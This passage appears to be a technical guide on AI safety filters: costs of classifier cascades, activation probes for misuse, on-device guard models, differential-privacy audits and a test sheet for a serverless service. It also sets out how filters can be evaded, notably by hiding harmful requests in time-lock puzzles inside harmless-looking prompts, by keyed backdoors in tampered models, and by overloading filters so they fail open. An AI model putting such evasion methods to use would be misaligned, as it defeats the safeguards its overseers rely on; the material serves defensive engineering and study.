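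### The average cost of a cascade

Let $c_1$ be the cost of the cheap check, $c_2$ the cost of the expensive one and $q$ the share of prompts that the first check passes on to the second. Every prompt incurs $c_1$, and a share $q$ also incurs $c_2$, so the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2.$$

Running a more compute-intensive second check only on the prompts that the first check flags takes less compute than running it on every prompt if $c_1 < (1-q)\,c_2$. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the compute each check uses per prompt, and $q$ is the fraction of prompts flagged. When attacks are rare, $q$ is close to the first check's false positive rate.

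If a cascade refuses a prompt only when both checks flag it, the first check can flag many harmless prompts without causing many refusals.

Suppose a phone runs a small classifier for 0.135 seconds on every prompt and a guard model for 2.5 seconds on the 3% that the classifier flags. The average delay is $0.135 + 0.03 \times 2.5$, or 0.21 seconds, about a twelfth of the guard's time. If the classifier flags 94% of attacks and the guard confirms 90% of those, the two together catch 85%. But a flagged prompt still takes 2.6 seconds, and the phone has to either keep both models in memory or load the guard each time a prompt is flagged.

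Anthropic's constitutional classifiers show how much compute a cascade can save in production. They are guard models trained on artificial examples that follow written rules, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

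That version checked prompts and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an exchange classifier, which checks each answer together with its prompt, because some harmful answers look innocent without the prompt. The paper then added a first stage that uses less compute, and finally replaced that stage with a probe. The last column of the table gives the number of serious failures that paid testers found.

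| System | Compute, relative to the first row | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer checks | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The formula fits these systems well. In the third row, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. With $c_2 = 1$, the average compute is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which matches the reported share. In the last row, the probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, so the average is about 0.055. This is 7.9 times less than 0.43, and Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of about 8. If the system in the first row uses 23.7% as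 much compute as the model, as in the earlier version, the system in the last row uses about 0.8%.

The evidence of better detection is weaker than the evidence of lower compute use. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the last system. At the first system's failure rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 serious failures on average, and would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. Skilled attackers who adapt to a prompt filter have generally found ways past it eventually, although getting past the best filters now takes many hours.

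### Probes in production

The simplest probe multiplies a token's activations $h$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^{\top} h + b)}}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Their probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token does not trigger an alarm. While the model is generating text, this requires storing only one number, a running average.

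On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as the larger of Anthropic's two separate classifiers, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifiers made different mistakes, so combining the two works better than using either alone.

Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a large language model given written instructions to classify each prompt. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The table compares Gemini with two probes. One averages the scores of all tokens, and the other takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, giving more weight to the most relevant ones.

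| Error | Average over all tokens | Highest ten-token average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

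The simple average fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the signal. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 points above the rest, they raise the average by 10 points in a prompt of 100 tokens, but by only about 0.001 in one of 900,000. Scoring the prompt by its highest-scoring short stretch avoids this. Attacks spread over several messages remain a weakness, and the language model is clearly better at detecting them.

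Kramár and colleagues also built a two-threshold cascade that accepts prompts with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high scores and sends the rest to Gemini. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini gave fewer errors than using the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. The cascade beat Gemini even at about a fiftieth of Gemini's cost, which by the formula above means sending it roughly 2% of prompts.

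In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a newer probe from the company Reflection AI that also keeps a summary of the conversation so far. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and monitors Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a validation set of harmless sessions. At that threshold, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful requests and actions and flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. A stricter threshold cut these figures to 65.0% and 0.09%.

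Kimi K3, a large language model given a written policy, caught 72.7% at the 5% setting. This comparison favours the probe because it was trained on about a million labelled examples, many from similar sessions. On isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

A probe that does little arithmetic can still cause delay. The probe has only 0.0015% as many parameters as Beam uses for each token, but running it on the same graphics processors reduced output by 4.8% with 64 users. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds because the server held back each token until its score arrived. Moving the probe to its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the server then needed five processors instead of four, so output per processor fell by about a fifth.

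Cascades that start with a probe can also monitor a model's own behavior. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI checks activations at every token its models generate and passes anomalies to automated investigators, which look for signs of data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards.

### What fits beside a one-billion-parameter model

According to *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters takes about 1.5 to 2 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A model with a billion parameters should therefore take 0.5 to 0.7 GB. The table shows what each filter would add. The probe's size assumes a model with 16 layers and 2,048 activations per layer, like the one Meta compressed.

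| Filter | Parameters | Added memory | Time per check on a phone | Fits beside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on all layers | 33,000 | 0.13 MB | should be negligible | yes |
| LiteLMGuard | 15 million | 15 to 60 MB | 0.135 s | yes |
| Smallest Qwen3Guard, at 4 bits | 0.6 billion | about 0.3 GB | not measured | yes |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 1.1 billion before the output layer was cut | 0.44 GB | up to 2.5 s to the first token | yes, but almost doubles the memory |
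| MobileGrail, smaller version | 1.6 billion | 1.10 GiB | 5.64 s | on phones with memory to spare |
| MobileGrail, larger version | 2 billion | 3.67 GiB | 4.70 s | only on high-end phones |
| An 8-billion-parameter guard, at 4 bits | 8 billion | about 4 GB | not measured | rarely |

A probe is the obvious choice if the developer can read the model's activations, but an app that uses a model built into the phone's operating system may not have that access. The developer also has to retrain the probe whenever the model changes. The production results come from much larger models. A small model's activations may separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly, so the developer should measure the probe's accuracy on the phone's own model.

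When activations are not accessible, a small classifier followed by a compressed guard model is a reasonable choice. Another option is to use the main model, with a second prompt, to classify the request as harmful or harmless. This takes little extra memory, but a tampered-with model may misclassify the request.

### A limit on filters that are much faster than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models, every filter that runs much faster than the model misses some harmful prompts.

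The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. The maker of such a puzzle can quickly hide a message in it, but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to open it. Extra processors do not help, because each step depends on the one before. Cryptographers have several candidates, all based on unproved assumptions about hard mathematical problems.

The theorem assumes a source of harmless prompts that can produce a great many different prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them. The developer may query the model while training the filter, but the filter cannot use the model's parameters or activations. For any such source, there is an attacker who works about as fast as the source, and a model that gives harmful answers to the attacker's prompts. No filter much faster than that model can tell the attacker's prompts from the harmless ones.

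Suppose a puzzle takes 1,000 units of computing time to open, and the model can use 2,000 units but the filter only 100. The attacker needs only a few units to lock a harmful request in the puzzle, which looks like a string of random bits. Writing a harmless prompt also involves random choices, such as which of several suitable words to use. The attacker uses the locked bits to make those choices, so the prompt reads like an ordinary harmless one.

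The model in the proof can recover the bits from the text, open the puzzle and follow the request. The filter can also recover the bits, but it runs out of time before it can open the puzzle. A harmless prompt would also give it random-looking bits. If the filter could reliably tell the two prompts apart, it would be extracting information from the puzzle in far less than 1,000 units, which contradicts the assumption.

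Let $f$ be the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags and $d$ the share of the attacker's prompts. Because the filter cannot distinguish the two kinds,

$$d \le f + \nu,$$

where $\nu$ is negligibly small. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% therefore catches about 1% of these attacks at most, no more than it would by flagging prompts at random.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes a worst case. The model in the proof searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and follows any instructions inside them. Ball and colleagues concede that this is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have later led to real attacks. Still, the theorem does not show that an ordinary chatbot behaves this way, or limit the share of other attacks that a filter can catch. In its tests, LiteLMGuard caught most of the harmful prompts with a tiny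 fraction of the protected models' computation.

A model from an untrusted source is a more serious concern. Ball and colleagues prove two further results for models that help an attacker, using either a secret key shared with the attacker or a public key. They cover every filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one slower than the model. Someone who tampers with a model before others download it could in principle build in such a key, and no prompt filter that lacks the secret could then guarantee safety.

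The main theorem does not cover a guard that can run for as long as the model. Ball and colleagues object that a guard this powerful would also need to be made safe, and that its owner could then use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection is weaker on a phone, where a guard may be as large as the main model but can output only a verdict.

The theorem also doesn't cover probes, because they use the model's internals. Once the model has solved the puzzle, the hidden request has to be present somewhere in its computation. A probe might detect it, but this isn't guaranteed, especially if the probe wasn't trained on similar examples.

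A filter might instead reword every prompt, much as blurring alters every image. Ball and colleagues show that this can also fail if text can be marked in a way that survives the kinds of rewording the filter uses.

Checking the answer avoids the problem when the harm is plain in the text. A guard can recognise readable instructions for making a weapon however the attacker hid the request. Ball and colleagues also prove a result for harm that is hard to recognise, again assuming time-lock puzzles. For any model, there is another with a similar running time whose answers have harmful consequences, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The harm here comes from acting on the answer. In their example, a business plan cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client.

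## Running and testing both defences on one platform

Researchers usually measure private training and input filtering separately. A developer who needs both has to work out how they affect each other and then test the combination on the machine that will run it.

### A protection layer on three clouds

Pathade and colleagues report the most complete serverless measurements. They ran the same models on AWS Lambda, Azure Functions and Google Cloud Functions. The models included ResNet-50, the classifier in Case B. The functions had 512 MB to 2 GB of memory and time limits of 30 to 60 seconds, so Case B is at the top of their range.

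The protection layer wraps the code that runs the model. Before deployment, it scans software packages and checks the model file for tampering. At run time, it looks for adversarial inputs, slows down suspicious clients and clears memory between requests. It also keeps logs for later investigation.

| Measure | Change with the layer |
|---|---|
| Memory | about 78 MB more per function |
| Latency, average | 8.7% longer |
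| Latency, models under 50 MB | 14.3% longer |
| Latency, models of 50 to 500 MB | 8.9% longer |
| Latency, models above 500 MB | 3.2% longer |
| Cold start | 12.3% longer |
| Highest throughput | 6.2% lower |
| Running cost | 11.4% higher |

The latency figures are consistent with a roughly fixed delay per request. A check that adds 14.3% to one model's running time adds 3.2% to that of a model that runs 4.5 times as long, so the relative slowdown is greatest for small models.

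ResNet-50's parameters take up 102.4 MB, which puts Case B in the middle group. On AWS, a request took 0.3 seconds when the function was already loaded and 3.2 seconds from a cold start. The layer would add about 27 milliseconds to each request in Case B and increase the cold start time to 3.6 seconds. On Azure, the cold start time would rise from 4.1 to 4.6 seconds. The extra 78 MB is about 4% of the function's memory. Private training does not change these figures.

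The layer detected 95.1% of adversarial inputs, and its overall false positive rate was 2.3%. At these rates, if one input in 10,000 is an attack, about 0.4% of alarms are correct.

These results are hard to apply to an input filter alone. Pathade and colleagues attribute most of the added latency to request validation and memory isolation together, so the filter's share is unknown. They do not name the attacks behind the 95.1%, how much the inputs were changed or the number of trials, and they report no test against an attacker who adapted to the filter. Some checks run asynchronously, so the model may still have answered a detected input. The overhead is too small for the filter to have run the model a second time on every request, which would roughly double the latency.

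The study contains no measurement of differential privacy. It lists membership inference among the threats but gives no detection rate for it.

### Whether private training makes a model easier to fool

A linear classifier shows how training noise could help an attacker. It computes a score $w^{\top}x + b$ and changes its answer when the score crosses zero. An attacker who may change every pixel by up to $a$ can move the score by at most $a\sum_i |w_i|$. The smallest change that succeeds is therefore

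$$a = \frac{|w^{\top}x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

Suppose an image has 3,072 values, the classifier gives 100 of them a weight of 0.1 and ignores the rest, and the score is 2. The weights add up to 10, so an attacker must change each of those 100 values by 0.2 to bring the score to zero. Adding noise of total length 1, spread over all the weights, leaves the score the same on average but raises the sum of the weights' absolute values to about 53, so changing every image value by 0.04 is enough.

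*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) compared neural networks trained with and without differential privacy on five measures, including resistance to FGSM and PGD attacks and accuracy on corrupted images. Private training reduced robustness in some settings and increased it in others. When the noise was very large, privacy and robustness no longer conflicted.

Such tests can mislead if the private model's gradients are useless to an attacker, because the attack then fails even though a small harmful change exists. This problem is called gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) avoids it by creating adversarial examples on one model and trying them on another. Examples from non-private models fooled private ones more easily than the reverse. This is better evidence of a real weakness, although a private model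 that is less accurate to begin with may also be easier to fool.

A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), also concludes that the noise can make a model more vulnerable. *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022), however, finds through theory and experiments that private models can be at least as robust as ordinary ones. It also reports some private models that no other model could beat on accuracy without being less robust. The effect seems to depend on the training settings, so a developer needs to test the private model against attacks rather than assume it is as robust as its non-private version.

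Defences against adversarial examples can weaken privacy. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites a test in which all six defences made membership inference more successful. Adversarial training can increase the influence of individual records, because the model learns to give the right answer for inputs close to each one. The paper also cites a rise in attack success from 19% to 95% under DP-SGD. It labels these attacks as membership inference, but private training should make membership inference harder, so the figures probably refer to adversarial attacks.

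A developer can combine adversarial training with DP-SGD, but it takes much more computation. If the trainer makes each adversarial example in seven steps, every record needs about eight forward and backward passes instead of one. The trainer must average the gradients from all copies of a record before clipping, as with other altered copies. If it clipped eight copies separately, that record could move the sum by $8C$.

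### Shifted confidence and filter thresholds

Many filters use the model's class probabilities, which private training can distort. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, found that privately trained models were poorly calibrated across a range of image and language tasks and identified per-example clipping as a major cause.

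Suppose a feature-squeezing filter flags an image when a slight blur changes the model's probabilities by more than 0.25, summed over the classes. With two classes, the probability of one class is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the model's score. Blurring a harmless image lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and the probability from 73% to 62%. The other class's probability rises by the same amount, so the total change is 0.22 and the image passes. If the private model's scores are twice as large, the probability falls from 88% to 73%. The total change is then 0.30, and the filter flags the same image.

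Temperature scaling divides all the scores by one number, chosen on held-out examples. Here, dividing by 2 would restore the original probabilities. Across seven tasks, private versions of this and a similar method reduced calibration error by an average factor of 3.1, with at most a minor loss of accuracy. Temperature scaling needs almost no extra memory or running time.

The developer should apply any such correction first and then set the filter's threshold on the private model. Both steps should use public data or count against the privacy budget.

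### What a filter can reveal about its users

DP-SGD protects training records but not the images that users later send to the model. A stateful filter stores information about those images, and its rejections can expose them.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) shows how an attacker can use Blacklight, a filter that compares queries from all accounts, to find out whether another user has already sent an image. The attacker submits the same image, and if the filter rejects it, someone has probably sent it before. In an experiment with 1,000 images that users had sent and 1,000 that they had not, the attacker classified all 2,000 correctly.

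Hashing the fingerprints does not help, because the filter does the comparison for the attacker. Returning a stored answer to an exact repeat hides that rejection, but the attacker can get around this by changing a few pixels. Keeping a separate history for each account would stop the leak between users but make the filter vulnerable again to attackers with many accounts.

Under differential privacy, a filter that reliably catches near copies cannot keep its history strongly private without also rejecting many harmless images. Suppose the filter accepts an image only 5% of the time when another user has already sent it. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ for that user's query, it may accept the same image at most $e \times 5\%$, or about 14%, of the time when nobody has sent it, so it must reject at least 86% of such harmless images. Even at $\varepsilon = 3$, the false positive rate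 would be at least 4.7%.

The query history can also protect privacy. *PrivMon* (Ko, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter for services that return only labels. It looks for the similar queries that membership inference and model inversion need in this setting. The filter compares neural network features instead of raw pixels, so it can match rotated copies, and it keeps only a sliding window of recent queries. It detected attacks after the first two queries, although some attacks need thousands. Its AUC was close to 1 for one kind of membership inference but only 0.69 to 0.92 for model inversion. An operator has to weigh this protection against the exposure of users' queries.

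Encrypting data so that the cloud provider cannot read it is a separate protection. *SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for both the model and the requests by running serverless models in protected areas of the processor. Other users could still learn from a shared filter's rejections. Ordinary logs also need protection, since the layer Pathade and colleagues tested records patterns in the model's inputs and outputs. The operator should delete fingerprints and logs after a short, set period, and keep the filter's secret hashing values outside the store.

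Output filters can leak training data in a similar way. Some language-model services block any text that matches the training set. If the service blocks a phrase that the model would otherwise produce, an attacker learns that the phrase was in the training data. DP-SGD cannot prevent this, because the filter checks outputs against the raw records. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* reports a simulation in which the blocked text included 1,000 private encryption keys and an attacker recovered about 90% of them, using roughly 340,000 queries for each.

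### Setting limits and measuring on the target

Testers should start an acceptance test by writing down the threat and a limit for every measurement, before anyone sees the results. They have to specify whether the attacker can copy the model, open many accounts or read the query store.

The assumption that an attacker has no copy of the model may not hold for long if the service is public. Pathade and colleagues trained substitute models that gave the same answer as the original 83% of the time after 8,000 queries and 96% after 25,000. Adversarial examples from the substitutes fooled the original in 78% of cases. The test should therefore include attacks prepared offline.

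Peak memory depends on the largest input and the number of simultaneous requests. A 12-megapixel photograph may arrive as a file of a few megabytes but takes 36 MB once the function unpacks it. If 64 such photographs arrive together, they need 2.3 GB before the model runs, which is more than Case B has. The tester should send the largest permitted input at the highest permitted concurrency.

Average latency can hide cold starts. If 2% of requests take 3.2 seconds and the rest take 0.3 seconds, the average is 0.36 seconds, but the slowest 1% all take 3.2 seconds. The tester should record the 99th percentile latency and list cold and warm requests separately. A thousand requests give only ten in the slowest 1%, so several thousand are better.

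On a microcontroller, the tester can measure current and voltage with the filter on and off. If the chip draws 5 milliamps at 3.3 volts, a filter that takes one millisecond uses 16.5 microjoules. At one reading a second, that adds up to 520 joules a year, about a fifth of the energy in a typical coin cell. A serverless customer normally cannot measure the machine's power use. Billed memory multiplied by billed time shows how much the filter adds to the cost, but is only a rough guide to energy.

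### Checking the privacy claim

NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidance for evaluating differential privacy claims. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023) set out the main checks in a draft. The final version, SP 800-226 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), replaced that draft and is the one to cite in an evaluation.

The draft treats the privacy unit, meaning whose or what data the guarantee covers, as in many ways more important than $\varepsilon$. It recommends protecting everything one user contributes, because if the guarantee covers only single taxi trips, the data can still reveal where somebody lives when that person makes the same trip every day.

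The same applies to several photographs of one person. If a guarantee of $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ covers one image, the general rule for $k$ images gives

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\big(1 + e^{\varepsilon} + \dots + e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\big).$$

If each image is protected with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a person with five images is protected only with $\varepsilon = 10$ and $\delta = 0.034$. This $\delta$ allows a complete failure of privacy in about one run in 30. For full-batch training with Gaussian noise, a tighter calculation keeps $\delta$ at $10^{-5}$ but gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 13. The developer can avoid this weakening by keeping one image per person, or by clipping and adding noise per person rather than per image.

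The next check is the privacy accounting. Near and Darais warn that the same guarantee can look very different depending on the choice of $\delta$. For example, $\rho = 0.1$ converts to $\varepsilon = 1.45$ at $\delta = 10^{-2}$ and to $\varepsilon = 4.39$ at $\delta = 10^{-20}$. They recommend publishing the original parameters and comparing guarantees at the same $\delta$, often $10^{-5}$. The record should also include tuning runs and retries after crashes. Any exact statistics the developer published from the same data need a separate assessment, because the guarantee does not cover them.

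The privacy guarantee of DP-SGD depends on how the trainer picks each batch, as well as on clipping and noise. Trainers often shuffle the data but calculate $\varepsilon$ as if each batch were sampled independently. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) measured the effect of this mismatch and found that, in some settings, the leakage exceeded the stated $\varepsilon$. The tester should read the data-loading code and confirm that it samples batches the way the privacy calculation assumes.

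Near and Darais also ask about secure storage, timing leaks and whether the organisation needs to collect the data at all. A breach of the raw records makes the guarantee meaningless, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

### Auditing with membership inference

An audit attacks the training procedure to look for more leakage than the claim allows. The simplest version trains many models with a chosen record and many without it, and the auditor guesses which is which. Let TPR be the share of models with the record that the auditor identifies, and FPR the share of other models that the auditor wrongly picks. Differential privacy requires $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, so

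$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

If the true rates are 30% and 2%, $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.7, and a claim of $\varepsilon = 2$ is false.

The number of models limits the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ that such an audit can prove. At 95% confidence, even perfect guessing on 100 models of each kind proves only that $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.3. With 1,000 of each, the bound rises to 5.6, but few developers can train 2,000 copies of ResNet-50.

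Newer auditing methods need only one training run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) cites work of this kind. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 artificial records, such as images with wrong labels, and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training set. After training, the auditor guesses the result of every toss. If training satisfies $\varepsilon = 2$, and ignoring $\delta$, the auditor can be right at most 88.1% of the time on average. More than 905 correct guesses would then occur in fewer than one in a hundred audits, so such a score is strong evidence of a mistake. The artificial records may slightly reduce the model's accuracy.

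An audit should start from the raw data, because errors can occur before DP-SGD begins. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* tested a system that removed near-duplicate images and then trained privately. The attacker added 256 near copies of one target image. Removing the target from the raw data therefore changed 256 images in the training set. For stated training $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 1.5 and 3, the estimated lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for the whole system were 7.5, 17 and 22, respectively.

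One guess for each of 128 models is too little evidence to prove values that high, so the estimates must rest on further statistical assumptions. The fault exists whether or not those assumptions hold, because a guarantee for one changed record does not cover 256 changed records.

A low audit score shows only that one attack on the chosen records failed. A better attack might succeed, so the score does not prove that the model is private. A mathematical guarantee covers every attack, but at a large $\varepsilon$ it may be too weak to mean much. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) therefore treats audits and guarantees as complementary. It also cites a warning that private machine learning often reaches acceptable accuracy only at values of $\varepsilon$ too large to be meaningful. An audit can reduce confidence in a claimed guarantee, such as $\varepsilon = 2$, but cannot make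 a weak one, such as $\varepsilon = 20$, strong.

### Attacking the filter

The tester should first attack the private model with the filter off. As the permitted change to the input grows, the attack should eventually succeed almost every time. If it does not, either the attack is faulty or the model has masked gradients. Adversarial examples made on a non-private model help the tester tell which.

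With the filter on, the tester should use an adaptive attack against both the model and the filter. An attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong answer and the filter lets it through. If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. If the filter is stateful, the tester should also try using many accounts, waiting for its history to expire and sending queries simultaneously.

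The tester needs a larger sample of harmless inputs. With 3,000 of them, the tester can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1% only if the filter flags at most 20. The sample should include dark and blurred photographs, consecutive video frames and automatic retries if the service will receive them. The tester should also count false positives separately for groups of users whose inputs look unusual.

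Results vary between private training runs, so Bao and Bindschaedler recommend several runs and a paired statistical test instead of comparing two single results. A developer can make these comparisons on public data.

### Breaking the service on purpose

If the input filter stops working, the service can either keep answering without it (failing open) or refuse to answer (failing closed). Failing closed suits a door lock that has a physical key as a backup, while failing open may suit a photo app, where a missed attack does little harm. The operator should choose in advance and then check that the software behaves that way.

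An attacker may cause the failure deliberately. Pathade and colleagues needed as few as 50 simultaneous requests to disrupt the service for functions with models above 500 MB. If the filter fails open under load, an attacker can disable it with such a burst of requests.

To test a stateful filter, the tester can disconnect the query store, delay its replies by ten seconds, make it return errors and replace it with an empty copy. The empty copy is the most dangerous fault because every search works normally but finds no match, so the filter fails open without raising an alarm. A simple safeguard is to store one known fingerprint and look it up regularly. If the lookup fails, the history is incomplete.

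The filter can still reject a harmless retry even if the function stores answers for repeated inputs. This happens when the function saves an image's fingerprint and then times out before it answers, which leaves no stored answer to return. The tester should kill the function at this point and check that the retry gets an answer. Giving each request a unique, signed number lets the filter recognise a retry, provided the filter accepts only the identical image with that number.

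Restarts need two further tests. Pathade and colleagues recovered earlier users' images, text, predictions and identifiers from temporary files and global variables on reused function instances. To check for this leak, the tester can send a marked image from one account, then search the instance for it during a request from another account. If the platform also runs differentially private training, the tester should stop a job after it has saved a model and confirm that the privacy record still counts that run.

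### A test sheet for Case B

The sheet below applies these checks to Case B on AWS, with a shared query store and the protection layer that Pathade and colleagues measured. The developer trained the model with differential privacy on another machine, with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 2 and $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$ per image. Attackers can open many accounts and train a substitute model. These conditions and all the limits are assumptions, and the fourth column marks the other assumed values.

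| Check | Limit | Value | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak memory, 64 requests at once | 1.8 GB | 4.4 GB | calculated from an assumed 60 MB per request and 400 MB of software | fail |
| Peak memory, 8 requests at once | 1.8 GB | 1.1 GB | same | pass |
| Average warm latency | 0.5 s | 0.35 s | Pathade and colleagues, plus an assumed 20 ms for the store | pass |
| Warm latency, 99th percentile | 1 s | 0.6 s | assumed | pass |
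| Cold start | 5 s | 3.6 s | calculated from Pathade and colleagues | pass |
| Extra running cost, as a stand-in for energy | 15% | 11.4% | Pathade and colleagues, without the store | pass |
| Privacy loss per person | $\varepsilon = 8$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon = 10$, $\delta = 0.034$ | calculated from an assumed five images per person | fail |
| Batch sampling matches the accounting | yes | yes | assumed | pass |
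| Audit with 1,000 artificial records | 905 correct guesses | 560 | assumed | no violation found |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 1% | 2.3% | Pathade and colleagues | fail |
| Successful adaptive attacks | 10% | – | not measured | open |
| Query store disconnected | refuse within 0.5 s | refuses after 0.2 s | assumed | pass |
| Retry after a timeout | gets an answer | gets an answer | assumed | pass |
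| Earlier user's data on a reused instance | none | none | assumed | pass |

This deployment should not go live yet. Allowing at most 20 requests at once would bring peak memory within the limit, though the operator may then need more instances. Keeping one image per person would restore the stated $\varepsilon$ of 2, but the developer would have to retrain on fewer images, with more noise relative to the signal.

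The false positive rate is harder to fix. Raising the filter's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through, and the published figures do not show how many. The tester therefore has to set the new threshold first and then run the adaptive attack to measure that number, because it cannot be assumed.
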